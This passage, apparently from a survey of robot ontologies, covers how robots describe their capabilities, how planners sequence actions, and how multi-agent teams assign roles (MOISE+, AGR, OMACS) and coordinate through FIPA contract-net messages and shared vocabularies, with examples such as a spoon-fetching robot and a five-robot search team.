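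The rule is still too permissive, as Dussard and colleagues acknowledge. The object may be too heavy for this gripper, or the robot may already be using the gripper for something else. If the tracking software crashes, every capability that depends on it should disappear. An OWL reasoner won't remove those capabilities by itself, because adding facts to an ontology never removes a conclusion. Another program has to detect the crash and delete the triple about the component. *Can I do it* (2024) reports that little or no attention had been given to the general problem of updating a robot's description of itself from sensor readings as outside conditions change.

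### Preconditions and effects

Even an accurate list of affordances doesn't guarantee that a robot can complete a sequence of actions. A TIAGo with only one gripper can hold a bowl and can open a cupboard, but it can't open the cupboard while holding the bowl. To represent this, the description of an action has to include what must be true beforehand and what the action changes.

Researchers on web services had already faced this problem. *OWL-S* (Martin, Burstein and colleagues, 2004) proposed an ontology that would let software agents find, use and combine web services, for example to make all the travel arrangements for a conference. W3C published the proposal as a member submission, which is not a standard and does not imply endorsement.

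OWL-S describes what a service does in four parts. Their example is a service that sells goods:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Information the service needs | Card number and expiry date |
| Output | Information it returns | A receipt |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | The credit card is valid |
| Effect | What the service changes | The card is charged |

Inputs and outputs concern information, while preconditions and effects concern the state of the world. For example, a customer who supplies the number of an expired card provides the input but does not meet the precondition that the card is valid.

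OWL-S describes each service with a profile that advertises it, a process model that sets out how it works step by step, and a "grounding" that gives the technical details of access, such as message formats and port numbers. OWL-S doesn't require the profile to agree with the process model. Martin and colleagues give the extreme example of a service with the profile of a travel agent but the process model of a bookseller. Agents looking for flights would select it, and it would request ISBNs from them. The description would still be valid OWL, so a buyer's agent that relied on the profile would discover the mismatch only during the transaction.

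### How a planner finds a sequence

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to a goal. Rezende Silva, John and colleagues (2026), in *Plan your Self-Adaptation!*, use the standard definitions from PDDL. A planning problem is a triple ⟨O, I, G⟩, where O is the set of objects, I is the set of facts that hold at the start, and G is the set of facts that must hold at the end. An action has a precondition, a set "add" of facts that it makes true, and a set "del" of facts that it makes false. Performing it in state s gives the new state

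s′ = (s \ del) ∪ add

To apply an action, the planner removes the deleted facts and then inserts the added ones. A plan is a list of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the final state contains G.

Suppose a robot with one gripper has to put a spoon on the table, and the spoon is in a closed drawer. It has three actions:

| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
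|---|---|---|---|
| Place spoon | holding spoon | spoon on table, gripper empty | holding spoon |
| Grasp spoon | gripper empty, drawer open, spoon in drawer | holding spoon | gripper empty, spoon in drawer |
| Open drawer | gripper empty, drawer closed | drawer open | drawer closed |

The table gives the actions in no useful order. The planner works out the order by checking which preconditions hold in each state:

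```
start         gripper empty, drawer closed, spoon in drawer
open drawer   gripper empty, drawer open, spoon in drawer
grasp spoon   drawer open, holding spoon
place spoon   drawer open, spoon on table, gripper empty
```

At the start, only "open drawer" is possible, because the robot isn't holding the spoon and can't reach it. Opening the drawer makes grasping possible, and grasping makes placing possible. The last state contains "spoon on table", so the planner stops. If the drawer were already open at the start, the plan would have only two actions, whereas a fixed procedure would still include the instruction to open it.

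The plan leaves the drawer open because the goal doesn't include the drawer's state. If the operator adds "drawer closed" to the goal and an engineer supplies a "close drawer" action that requires an empty gripper, the planner puts that action at the end of the plan. The planner discards the branch that closes the drawer right after opening it, because that branch returns to the starting state. With hundreds of actions, there are far more branches, and most of a planner's design concerns how to avoid exploring them all.

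An OWL reasoner cannot do this search from the same descriptions, because it derives what follows from one set of facts and each action changes the facts. It can help determine which preconditions hold in a particular state, but another program must produce the next state and compare alternative sequences of actions.

### Translating an ontology for a planner

Engineers can keep the ontology and translate it into a form that a planner accepts. Sirin, Parsia and colleagues did this for OWL-S in *HTN Planning for Web Service Composition Using SHOP2*. SHOP2 is a hierarchical planner, which uses stored methods to divide a large task into smaller ones until it reaches actions that an agent can perform. They proved that their translation preserves the meaning of the service descriptions. The proof covers only the translation, so a service with a false description produces a plan that fails.

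Rezende Silva and colleagues apply the same approach to robots that may have to reconfigure themselves during a mission. In one scenario, an underwater vehicle finds a pipeline and then inspects it. An OWL ontology describes the vehicle's six thrusters and three search patterns at different altitudes, each with the water visibility it needs. Their system, PLANTA, translates this ontology into PDDL and adds it to the mission description, so the planner can treat a change of configuration as an action in the plan. An earlier system, ROSA, chose a configuration only when each action began, so it could not account for how that choice would affect later actions.

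PLANTA turns axioms into derivation rules, which the planner uses to work out further facts in each state. Under the same approach, the kitchen axiom that a vessel containing hot liquid is a hot vessel would become:

hotVessel(v) ← vessel(v) ∧ ∃c (contains(v, c) ∧ hotLiquid(c))

After the robot pours out the coffee, the planner no longer treats the mug as hot, because planners of this kind treat any fact they cannot derive as false. An OWL reasoner would not conclude either way, since an empty mug can still be hot. Translating an axiom can therefore change which conclusions follow from it, even if the rule looks the same. An engineer who relied on this axiom for safety would need to add a separate fact about the mug's temperature.

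In a navigation scenario with a ground vehicle, the median planning run was 3.00 times faster with PLANTA than with an earlier method by Cámara and colleagues, and its peak memory use was 6.84 times smaller. The earlier method computes an optimal policy, while PLANTA accepts any plan that meets the requirements. The earlier method had needed 15.1 seconds on average for a map of 58 points with six configurations. The two produced nearly identical path lengths and estimates of remaining battery, so in this scenario PLANTA was faster with little loss of quality. Rezende Silva and colleagues also ran PLANTA on the underwater scenario to show that it could work with robot software. Neither experiment tests whether the ontology describes the vehicle correctly.

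PLANTA's execution software keeps checking preconditions while the robot works and requests a new plan when one becomes false. If the spoon slips onto the floor, "holding spoon" becomes false, so the robot doesn't try to place the spoon. With only the three actions above, the planner would then find no plan, since none of them picks up a spoon from the floor. The checks depend on the sensors, so if the gripper wrongly reports that it is still holding the spoon, the robot completes the motion and the software may record a spoon on the table.

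### The IEEE task ontology

The IEEE working group on robot tasks set out to make such descriptions portable between manufacturers. *Towards a Robot Task Ontology Standard* (Balakirsky, Schlenoff and colleagues, 2017) describes plans for an ontology that would define what a task is, and a shared repository of reusable tasks and capabilities. Its manufacturing example includes "skills" such as grasping a part, each with preconditions and expected effects. A planner could combine skills from different vendors, and the robot could use the same conditions to detect errors during assembly.

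The group could not take its definition of a task from SUMO, the upper ontology that the IEEE standards build on. SUMO's closest class is a process that an agent performs for a purpose, but SUMO restricts such processes to cognitive agents, which it defines as biological organisms, so robots are excluded. The group's draft therefore places tasks among propositions, alongside goals, and links each task to the robot behaviour that realises it.

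A purchase for Eve, a laboratory robot that searches for new drugs, illustrates why Balakirsky and colleagues wanted a standard. Eve's team needed equipment that could transfer tiny volumes of liquid. The team used an existing ontology of laboratory actions to describe the job to suppliers, and chose a machine that met the description. But the ontology couldn't express how the machine had to connect to Eve. The suppliers misunderstood this requirement, the machine arrived without the software access the team needed, and the team had to negotiate again. The ontology had worked for the part of the job it covered, and Balakirsky and colleagues expected a broader standard to cover the rest.

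In 2017 the group planned to validate its work with two pilot control systems, at least one of them in manufacturing. IEEE approved the ontology as IEEE 1872.1-2024 in February 2024 and published it that June. IEEE describes it as a way to represent, reason about and communicate task knowledge, including between the levels of a hierarchical planner, but reports no results from the pilots. The use cases in the 2017 paper, including Eve's, were written to argue for the standard before it existed. IEEE RAS has not finished its practical guide, and engineers who adopt the standard have little published experience to draw on.

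### TASK-MATS and the orchestrator

An activity can also be divided among several robots. The TASK-MATS project aims to have an AI orchestrator split a goal into tasks, assign each task to a robot with the right capabilities, and verify the results. McCain, Jaldi and colleagues presented the project's ontology in *Towards a Modular Ontology for Autonomous Robotic Orchestration* at a workshop in December 2025.

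In their design, a goal has tasks and a success state, so the orchestrator can compare the outcome with what the operator wanted. Martorana and colleagues left this for future work on OntoBOT, and hope to model the state of the environment before and after each action. A TASK-MATS task can depend on other tasks, and it specifies the objects it requires and the "archetype", a type of robot defined by a set of capabilities. An Explorer, for instance, needs certain sensors and ways of moving. McCain and colleagues distinguish an archetype from a role, which a robot has only when it is given a particular assignment.

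For breakfast, such an orchestrator could assign the fetching to HSR and the serving to UR3, and make the serving depend on the fetching. Someone would still have to add the requirement, missing from the OntoBOT comparison, that HSR leave the bowl and milk within UR3's reach.

The ontologies also differ in how large a task can be. McCain and colleagues define a task as the smallest unit of work, which cannot be divided. In OntoBOT, a task consists of one or more actions. Balakirsky and colleagues allow subtasks to any depth. An orchestrator that received "serve food" from an OntoBOT graph as a single task would look for one robot to do all of it, even if several could share the work.

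TASK-MATS cannot yet be used to test such an assignment. McCain and colleagues had completed five of the nine steps in their development method, producing diagrams of the main classes and relations. They had yet to write the axioms or validate the modules, and they report no trial with robots. Until they add axioms that tie each archetype to its capabilities, a reasoner will not reject an Explorer that cannot move.

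## Roles and how they are assigned

An orchestrator that divides a job among several robots has to record which robot is doing which part, and engineers use roles for this. A role is a position in a team, with duties and permissions, that an agent can take up and leave. In a robot's description, a role is easy to confuse with the robot's type or abilities.

| Statement about robot R3 | What it describes | When it stops being true |
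|---|---|---|
| R3 is a robot | Kind | When R3 no longer exists |
| R3 can search a building | Capability | When its camera breaks, for example |
| R3 is the team's scout | Role | When the team gives the job to another robot |

A robot's role is separate from its type and its capabilities. If a robot called R3 stops being the scout, it is still a robot and still has its camera, so it could scout again later. Being able to scout doesn't make it the scout, since a team may have five robots that can search and need only two to do so. A robot can also have the role without the capability. If R3's camera breaks during a mission, R3 is still the scout until somebody replaces it, and the team needs a record of this because nobody is searching.

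If an author wrote an axiom that every robot with wheels and a camera is a scout, a reasoner would classify all five robots as scouts, and any rule about the duties of scouts would apply to all of them.

### The MOISE+ model

*A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) proposed MOISE+, a formal model of how a multi-agent system is organised. Earlier models usually covered either a team's roles or its plans. Agents with only plans have no guidance when none of the plans can work, while agents with only roles must devise a joint plan every time they want to act together. MOISE+ describes roles and plans in separate parts and connects them in a third, so a designer who changes the plans needs to adjust only the connections, not the roles.

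The first part, which is structural, lists the roles and the groups in which agents play them. Roles can inherit from one another. In the paper's example of a soccer team, "attacker" is a sub-role of "player", so the coach's authority over players extends to attackers. Authority is one of three links between roles. The other two allow agents to communicate with each other and to keep information about each other. An authority link also permits communication, and a communication link also permits keeping information.

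The structural part also specifies compatibilities and cardinalities. A compatibility allows an agent that already has one role to take another, and two roles are incompatible unless the designer declares them compatible. Cardinalities set the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role and of subgroups in each group. A group is "well formed" when it stays within these limits and its subgroups are also well formed.

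A team can fail to be well formed even if all its subgroups are well formed. The soccer team in *Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010) needs exactly one leader, who must play in either the defence or the attack. Neither subgroup needs a leader of its own. If Cafu, a midfielder in the attack, gives up the leader role, both subgroups remain well formed but the team does not. He cannot fix this by leading the defence, because a player can be both midfielder and leader only within the same group.

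The second part is functional. It breaks a goal down into a tree of subgoals using three operators: sequence, parallelism and choice. Here is a tree for a team of robots searching one floor of a building:

```
search floor    =  set up radio link, survey floor, deliver report   (sequence)
survey floor    =  inspect rooms ‖ draw map                          (parallelism)
deliver report  =  send by radio | carry outside                     (choice)
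```

The robots set up the link before they survey the floor. They can inspect rooms and draw the map at the same time, but must finish both. They deliver the report in exactly one of two ways. A designer can attach a success rate to each line, because achieving the subgoals does not always achieve the goal above them. A rate of 0.85 means the plan is expected to work 85% of the time, and the system updates the rate from experience.

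The designer then groups goals into missions. An agent that commits to a mission commits to all its goals, but pursues each one only after the team has achieved the goals that precede it in the sequence. Like roles, missions have a minimum and maximum number of agents. The search could have three missions: "link" to set up the radio link, "inspect" to inspect rooms, and "map" to draw the map and deliver the report.

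The third part is deontic, meaning that it concerns duties and permissions. It specifies which roles must or may take on which missions, and when:

```
obl(relay,  link,    any time)
obl(scout,  inspect, any time)
obl(mapper, map,     any time)
per(mapper, inspect, 06:00–22:00)
```

The first line obliges every agent in the relay role to commit to the link mission, and the last allows the mapper to help inspect rooms during the day. An obligation implies a permission, but an agent can still fail to meet an obligation. Sub-roles inherit both obligations and permissions. A permission can have consequences for other agents. In the soccer example, the goalkeeper may start a rehearsed attack, and once it does, players whose roles have obligations in that attack must take part. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*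 (2025) applies these roles and missions to agents that learn their behaviour.

Agents move the plan forward by reporting that they have achieved their goals. The tutorial includes a team of agents that writes a paper. The sample code for the title prints "Writing title!" and reports the goal as satisfied, which is enough to demonstrate the coordination but produces no title. The model has rules against reports from agents that are not committed to the goal and against reports that come too early in the sequence. Other means are needed to check whether a report is true, such as the observations of the floor in the cleaning example.

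### A search team of five robots

Designers write a MOISE+ specification in XML, a general format for structured documents, and not as an OWL ontology. The central lines for the search team would be:

```
<role id="scout"  min="2" max="3"/>
<role id="relay"  min="1" max="2"/>
<role id="mapper" min="1" max="1"/>

<compatibility from="scout" to="mapper" scope="intra-group" bi-dir="false"/>
<compatibility from="relay" to="mapper" scope="intra-group" bi-dir="false"/>
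```

A scout moves through the building, a relay stays in place to pass on radio signals, and the mapper combines the readings into a map. A robot can't move around and stay in place at the same time, so scout and relay should be the only incompatible pair of roles. Mapping requires only computation, so a scout or a relay can also be the mapper.

The two compatibilities have to be one-way because compatibility in MOISE+ is transitive. If both worked in both directions, scout would be compatible with mapper and mapper with relay, which would make scout compatible with relay. One-way compatibility avoids this, but it makes the order in which a robot takes on roles matter. A scout can also become the mapper, but a robot that is already the mapper cannot also become a scout.

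Here are two ways of assigning the roles:

| Robot | Valid assignment | Invalid assignment |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Scout | Scout |
| R2 | Scout | Scout |
| R3 | Scout and mapper | Scout and relay |
| R4 | Relay | Relay |
| R5 | Relay | Mapper |

Both assignments have three scouts, two relays and one mapper, so both meet every minimum and maximum. The second violates only the compatibility constraint, because R3 is both a scout and a relay.

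*Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013) sets out when the software checks each constraint. When an agent asks for a role, the software checks that the role belongs to the group, that the group has not reached the maximum, and that the role is compatible with those the agent already has. By default it refuses a request that fails any of these checks, so R3 would remain a scout and never become a relay.

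The software cannot enforce minimums in this way, because every team starts with no members. Instead, a group has to be well formed before it can take responsibility for a plan. If R5 in the invalid assignment had no role, the team would have no mapper and could not start the search. During the search, the software by default prevents a robot from leaving a role if this would take the team below a minimum. But the record changes only when an agent adopts or leaves a role. If a scout's battery runs out, the team is still recorded as well formed until a program removes the robot from the role.

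### Choosing among valid assignments

The constraints on the search team allow 450 role assignments, since there are 90 ways to choose the scouts and relays and any of the five robots can be the mapper. If every robot must have at least one role, 100 remain. All of them pass the same checks, even though some would produce a much better search.

In MOISE+, agents choose which roles to request. In the tutorial's paper-writing team, the programmer gives each agent a preferred role, which the agent requests when a suitable group appears. The team can have only one editor, so if two agents requested that role, the first to ask would get it, even if the second would be a better editor.

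None of these checks tests capability either. A robotic arm bolted to a bench could become a scout as long as the team had fewer than three scouts. Engineers could prevent this by first comparing the affordances each role requires with those the robot enables, as Martorana and colleagues did for kitchen tasks. This would rule out the arm but would not rank the remaining robots.

DeLoach and colleagues developed the Organisation Model for Adaptive Computational Systems (OMACS). *Active Exploitation of Redundancies in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Systems* (2021) describes the model's main concepts as goals, roles, agents and capabilities. MOISE+ only records whether an agent is suitable for a role, while OMACS analyses the agent's capabilities and quantifies how much agents and roles can contribute to the organisation's success. Both models control behaviour through tasks that a designer has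 defined in advance, rather than by planning the agents' actions.

With scores, choosing roles becomes an optimisation problem. Let s(a, r) be the score of robot a in role r, and let x(a, r) be 1 if the robot has that role and 0 otherwise. In a simple version for the search team, a program looks for the values of x that

- maximise Σ s(a, r) · x(a, r), the total score over all robots and roles
- keep the number of robots in each role, Σₐ x(a, r), between its minimum and maximum
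- satisfy x(a, scout) + x(a, relay) ≤ 1 for every robot, so that none is both a scout and a relay.

The best robot for a role should not always get it, because a different assignment may give the team a higher total score. Suppose a team needs one more scout and one more relay. R1 scores 9 as a scout and 8 as a relay, while R2 scores 8 as a scout and 3 as a relay. Making R1 the scout and R2 the relay gives a total of 9 + 3 = 12, while swapping their roles gives 8 + 8 = 16.

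This total is only as accurate as the individual scores, and it assumes that each robot contributes independently of the others. A second scout with a thermal camera may find little that the first missed, and a scout with an ordinary camera might add more despite its lower score. A designer can account for this by scoring whole teams, but must then estimate many more scores.

An OWL reasoner does not find the best assignment, because it does not rank consistent assignments. It is also harder to check that an assignment is the best than to check that it is valid. A supervisor can confirm that the search team is valid by counting roles and looking for one forbidden pair. To confirm that no other valid team scores higher, the supervisor has to solve the optimisation problem or check a proof from the program that solved it.

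### AGR and roles in description logic

An older and simpler model, AGR, is named after its three concepts: agent, group and role. *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (Abbas, Shaheen and Amin, 2015) describes a group as the basic unit for gathering agents together. An agent can belong to several groups and have several roles, but each role is local to one group. A robot could therefore be the scout of a search team and also an ordinary member of a group that shares a charging station.

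AGR places no restrictions on how an agent works internally, so the same group could contain a hand-programmed agent and a learned one. Its group structures list the required roles and how they interact. Hübner and colleagues class AGR among the models that concentrate on roles instead of joint plans, and they wanted MOISE+ to cover both. A designer who used AGR for the search team could define scouts and relays, but would have to describe the order of the search elsewhere.

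*Role-Based Induced Social Norms in Computational Multi-Agent Systems* (Neruda and Kazík, 2011) uses description logic to express an organisation based on AGR. The agents divide up data-mining work, with one managing the task, one supplying data, and others training a neural network. Each role is a subclass of Agent, and an agent takes a role when the ontology gains a statement that it belongs to that class. In the search team, this would be the triple "R3 type Scout".

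The triple has the same form as "R3 type Robot", so the ontology needs some other way to show that one is temporary and the other is not. It also leaves out the group. Neruda and Kazík record group membership separately, with a relation that gives each agent at most one group, although AGR allows several. An author who needs more detail can treat the role-taking as an individual, like the handover of the mug:

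```
scouting1   type      Scouting
scouting1   playedBy  R3
scouting1   inGroup   searchTeam
```

When R3 stops scouting, a program can add an end time to scouting1 and keep the record. This leaves "R3 type Robot" untouched.

The number of agents in a role is harder to check in OWL. An author could express the maximum of three scouts as SearchTeam ⊑ ≤3 hasMember.Scout. If the data listed four scouts in one team, a reasoner would not necessarily report an error, because OWL allows two names to refer to the same individual. The reasoner would conclude that at least two of the names refer to one robot, and it would report a contradiction only if the ontology also stated that the four robots are different. A missing mapper causes no error either, because under OWL's open-world assumption the team may have a mapper that the data does not list.

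Neruda and Kazík therefore split their ontology in two. A reasoner uses one part, under the open-world assumption, to derive new facts about agents and roles. The other part contains constraints, which their software converts into SPARQL queries and runs under the closed-world assumption. One constraint is that certain types of request go to only one agent. A central program, the role ontology agent, keeps the record of roles and groups up to date. Other agents send it proposed changes, and it rejects any that violate a constraint. They can also query it to find an agent with a particular role. This gives the system one place to check, but agents cannot register a change of role while the central program is down.

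### A trial with firefighters

A person can also choose between valid candidates. *Ontology Design for Task Allocation and Management in Urban Search and Rescue* (Saad, Hindriks and Neerincx, 2018) presents an OWL 2 ontology for firefighters working with remotely operated robots. It records a person's or robot's role, capabilities and current status separately. For example, someone may have the role of ground-robot operator, be trained as a paramedic, and currently be idle. The ontology also includes people's workloads and robots' battery levels.

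Each task has a list of required capabilities. When the team leader creates a task to photograph a barrel, the system suggests available operators whose ground robot has a high-resolution camera and enough battery. For a task to collect a sample, it suggests operators whose robot has an arm. The leader then picks one of the suggested operators.

Three teams of firefighters tried the system over two days at a training site in Rozenburg, in the Netherlands, after an introduction of about 20 minutes. The scenario was an explosion at an industrial site. The leader had to send a flying robot to look around, a ground robot to photograph an unidentified barrel, and a ground robot with an arm to close it. The system was set up for four people and three robots.

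Saad and colleagues interviewed the teams informally after each run. All three leaders found the concepts clear and the support for assigning tasks intuitive, though they needed time to get used to it because they normally take notes on paper. They also wanted a simpler form with default values for fields such as battery level. The operators did not update the status of their tasks while working. Firefighters explained that in a real mission they report only when they finish or run into a problem, so the leader's screen could be out of date.

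Saad and colleagues conclude that the ontology helps leaders allocate and manage tasks. The interviews are good evidence that firefighters could understand its vocabulary after a short introduction, but they only weakly support the claim that it improves assignments. No team did the same exercise with paper notes for comparison, and the paper gives no measurements of speed or of how well the leaders chose. There were also only three robots, so a leader could probably have remembered which one had an arm without using the ontology.

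### When an explicit organisation is worth having

Jensen (2010), in *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, directly compared two teams of agents in a version of the computer game Bomberman, where teams move through a maze and try to eliminate each other with bombs. Jensen built one team in Jason, a language for programming agents, and put all the coordination into the agents' own code. The other team used J-MOISE+, which adds a MOISE+ organisation to Jason. The comparison covered code structure, development speed, performance and debugging, among other things. Jensen did not treat the game results as a sufficient measure, since a win might only reflect a better strategy, and reported the findings as descriptions without figures.

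The explicit organisation made the program easier to structure. Jensen had to decide what the team should achieve before working out how, and J-MOISE+ then gave each agent its next goal automatically. In the version without an organisation, getting agents to move correctly from one goal to the next was one of the main difficulties.

But the agents without an explicit organisation reacted faster, adapted more easily, were more robust and played better overall. In the J-MOISE+ team, an agent that completed a goal had to report it to an agent that managed the organisation, then wait for the next goal. The agent exploring the maze waited for a new plan after every exploration, while its counterpart in the other team immediately chose another place to go. Jensen attributes the result partly to this communication overhead. Current versions may not have the same delays. The 2010 tutorial already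 described J-MOISE+ as outdated and pointed to a replacement, and the Moise software now comes with a larger platform called JaCaMo.

With J-MOISE+, an agent also could not find out whether it was allowed to join a group until it tried. If it was refused, the error message did not give a reason that the agent could use, although the specification contained the rule that had blocked it. The agent therefore could not tell whether to wait for a place, give up another role or look for a different group.

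Jensen concludes that an explicit organisation is most useful in a system with many agents and a complicated structure, such as one for reviewing conference papers, where some agents depend on results from others. It would add little to a personal assistant with one or two agents, or to a large network of sensors that each do one fixed job. The Bomberman teams give only limited support for this advice, since they come from one game and one programmer. But the advice fits the results, because the J-MOISE+ team had the overhead of exchanging messages about its organisation even though its agents had little to coordinate.

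## Coordination through a shared vocabulary

Jensen's agents lost time exchanging messages about their organisation, but few teams can work without messages. Even after a search team has assigned its roles, the scouts have to report what they find, and some robot has to take on any unplanned jobs. Links between roles can determine who may contact whom, but the team still needs a message format, a protocol and a content vocabulary.

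| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Message form | What kind of act the message performs | A request, a statement of fact, a proposal |
| Protocol | Who may send what next | An agent that receives a call for proposals may propose or refuse |
| Content vocabulary | What the words in the message mean | "Bay 4" is the loading bay beside the north door |

An ontology supplies the vocabulary. Two robots can agree on the first two rows and still deliver a crate to the wrong place.

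The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association of companies and universities, wrote standards that keep these parts separate. Its message specification (FIPA 2001) defines one field for the type of act, called the performative, and others for the protocol, the content and the ontology that gives the content its meaning. Only the performative is mandatory. A sender may leave out the ontology if all the agents already know which one applies. This is convenient in a closed team, but a newcomer can't tell from the message which ontology to use. The protocol field is also optional, though FIPA warns developers that doing without a protocol is "an extremely ambitious undertaking". The message structure became a full standard in December 2002 (FIPA 2002).

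### A transport job under the contract net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed that networked computers should share out work by a kind of tendering. A computer with a task to assign acts as manager and announces it, others bid, and the manager awards a contract. The winner can split the task and become a manager itself. FIPA (2002) standardised a slightly modified version that adds rejection and confirmation messages.

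Suppose a warehouse dispatcher wants a crate moved as soon as possible. Its software sends a call for proposals, or cfp, to three robots:

```
performative      cfp
sender            dispatcher
receiver          R1, R2, R3
protocol          fipa-contract-net
ontology          warehouse
conversation-id   job31
reply-by          10:00:30
content           move crate7 from dock2 to bay4; bid a duration
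```

The exchange then runs as follows:

1. R3 is charging, so it sends a "refuse" message.
2. R1 proposes to do the job with a duration of 6, and R2 proposes a duration of 5.
3. After the deadline, the dispatcher accepts R2's proposal and rejects R1's. Proposals are binding under the FIPA protocol, so R2 is now committed to the job.
4. R2 moves the crate and reports that it has finished. If it could not finish, it would send a "failure" message.

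Because of the deadline, the dispatcher doesn't wait forever for a robot that never answers, and it rejects any late proposal. A robot that cannot interpret a message can reply "not-understood" at any point.

All the robots have followed the protocol, but the dispatcher may have chosen the slower robot. Suppose R1 counts minutes from when the dispatcher accepts its bid, while R2 counts from when it lifts the crate. If R2 needs 3 minutes to reach the dock, it will finish 8 minutes after acceptance, and R1 would have finished after 6. Neither robot would send "not-understood", because each has its own definition of "duration".

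To make the bids comparable, the warehouse ontology has to define these terms:

| Term | What the definition must fix |
|---|---|
| duration | The unit, and the events at which counting starts and stops |
| move | Whether the job includes unloading the crate |
| crate7, dock2, bay4 | Which object and which places the names refer to |
| price, if the dispatcher asks for one | The currency, and whether it covers the robot's trip back |

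The ontology could define "duration" as the number of minutes from acceptance until the robot releases the crate at its destination. R2's programmers would then know what to calculate, but a reasoner cannot check that their code follows the definition, because a 5 calculated in the wrong way is still a valid number. The dispatcher could time each job and compare the result with the bid, but it would discover the problem only after choosing the wrong robot.

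Smith's version already included a "bid specification", in which the manager lists the information it wants from bidders. In his example, a simulated sensor network that maps vehicle traffic, managers ask for each bidder's position and the name and type of its sensors. This gives the bids a common form. A bid specification would have made both robots state a duration, but would not have ensured that they meant the same thing by it. Smith's software came with a few general terms such as TASK and TYPE, and users had to add terms such as SENSOR for their own field. He says that specifying the content for a particular field is difficult and that the protocol leaves this task to the user.

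Agents with different preferences can still use the protocol. Smith's managers want sensors spread across their area, while the sensor nodes want the nearest manager, because communication is easier over a short distance. Both can pursue these preferences as long as they use "position" to mean the same thing. Smith also doubted that a single priority number would be enough for bidders to rank tasks, since it would assume that they all agreed on what makes a task important.

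### SO-MRS and the broken robot

A robot that breaks down while moving a crate can report the failure through the FIPA contract net, but the protocol doesn't cover what should happen to the crate. FIPA explicitly leaves the effects of cancelling an action to more detailed protocols. *SO-MRS* (Skarzynski, Stepniak and colleagues, 2017) describes an architecture for teams of different robots in which a shared ontology also supports recovery.

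Each robot in SO-MRS offers services, which it publishes in a registry. As in OWL-S, a service's description includes inputs, outputs, a precondition and an effect. It can also include attributes such as cost and average completion time. Some services change the physical world, some recognise situations, and some process data. A repository stores the ontology and current maps of the environment, and a task manager finds and combines services.

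The ontology is small, with only attributes, relations, types and objects. Objects are either physical, meaning robots can recognise them directly, or abstract, meaning they are made up of other objects. A furniture leg is physical, and its type lists properties such as position, weight and shape. A room is abstract because it consists of walls, a floor, doors and the relations between them. Skarzynski and colleagues consider the IEEE robot ontologies too complex for this purpose and restrict theirs to what robots can measure, recognise or evaluate.

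In their main example, a client wants a jar moved to a platform:

```
precondition   Jar002 isOn ?Shelf
effect         Jar002 isOn Platform001
```

The question mark makes "Shelf" a variable, so the jar may start on any shelf. For a longer job, a planner first produces an abstract plan, a graph of service types with links showing which types must come before others. This job needs only one service type, TransferObject. The task manager sends the precondition and effect to the two robots that offer it, and both reply with terms. The second robot is faster but the first is much cheaper, so the task manager accepts the first and cancels the second.

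The first robot picks up the jar, and then its drive fails. Its gripper and its control unit still work, so it puts the jar on the ground and sends a "Failed" message with the jar's coordinates, 12.5, 1.3 and 7. The task manager asks the second robot for terms again, this time with those coordinates as the precondition. The second robot fetches the jar and puts it on the platform.

The recovery works because the first robot describes the new situation in terms the second can use as a starting point. A report of "drive error 14" would not have told the second robot where to go. The coordinates must also mean the same thing to both robots. If the robots measured from different corners of the room, the second would drive to the wrong place.

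A robot that fails completely cannot send such a message. The task manager then has to use a service that recognises situations, such as a patrolling robot, if one is available. The task manager may also arrange a "compensation", which restores the original state or produces another from which the job can continue. Skarzynski and colleagues concede that a universal recovery mechanism is hard to design even for simple transport jobs.

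The team built SO-MRS twice, first with Pioneer 3 mobile robots between 2005 and 2008, and later, in revised form, with a Unity 3D simulation. They consider the use of a simulation irrelevant to testing the architecture, ontology and protocols. This is reasonable for testing the order of messages, but less so for testing the ontology, because the software generated the simulated world from the repository. Every object therefore matched its description from the start, whereas in a real room a robot could mistake one jar for another. The recovery test was also favourable, since the broken robot could still put down the jar and report where it was. Skarzynski and colleagues mention tests of more complex tasks with failures, but give no success rates.

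### Vehicles that carry their own descriptions

SO-MRS allows several task managers and registries, but a robot that cannot reach any of them cannot find help. Underwater vehicles often have this problem because their communication links are slow and unreliable. In *Towards an Ontology for Autonomous Robots*, part of the early IEEE work on the subject, Paull, Raffo and colleagues (2012) proposed a more decentralised design. Each vehicle would carry a "manual" describing its limits and the services it can offer, such as relaying messages. It would also store what it knows about its neighbours' capabilities, so it could look for a partner without asking a central registry. However, this stored information can go out of date when a neighbour breaks down or leaves.

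In the mine-hunting example, two underwater vehicles depend on a shared vocabulary. One searches the seabed in parallel tracks and reports mine-like objects, and the other inspects each object in a star-shaped pattern to identify the targets. The ontology would define "target", "mine-like object" and the priority of each. If the second vehicle treated every mine-like object as an identified target, it might skip the inspection it was meant to carry out.

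Agents that share a vocabulary can still conflict over resources. Paull and colleagues classify situations by whether the agents have compatible objectives, enough resources and sufficient abilities. They use "obstruction" for situations where only the resources are lacking. For example, two robots that need the same charger must still decide which one goes first, even if they understand each other perfectly. The paper describes work in progress that Paull and colleagues planned to test in simulation, so it offers no evidence that the design works.

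### Translating between ontologies

Robots from different manufacturers may come with different ontologies. To communicate, they need an alignment, a set of correspondences between terms in the two ontologies, such as Pomme ≡ Apple. In an experimental specification for an ontology service, FIPA (2001) proposed a dedicated "ontology agent" that other agents could ask for definitions, translations or a common ontology.

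Sometimes the agents can avoid translation. In one of FIPA's scenarios, a seller sends a customer a call for proposals that uses a wholesale products ontology the customer doesn't know. The ontology agent tells the customer that the wholesale ontology extends a simpler products ontology, which the customer does know. The customer then asks the seller whether they can use the simpler one.

When agents do have to translate, FIPA distinguishes how much survives:

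| Level | What happens to the meaning | FIPA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Nothing is lost and no contradiction appears | English "citrus" becomes French "agrume" |
| Weak | Some terms or relations disappear | French "poire" (pear) has no equivalent in a smaller English ontology |
| Approximate | Some statements may become false | "Coriander" in Chinese and European cooking |

In the coriander example, the ontology for Chinese cooking classifies the plant as a sort of parsley because cooks use its leaves, while the European one classifies it as a sort of pepper because cooks use its seeds. Translating the word is useful because both ontologies refer to the same plant, but an agent that also transfers all the plant's properties from one ontology to the other will get some of them wrong.

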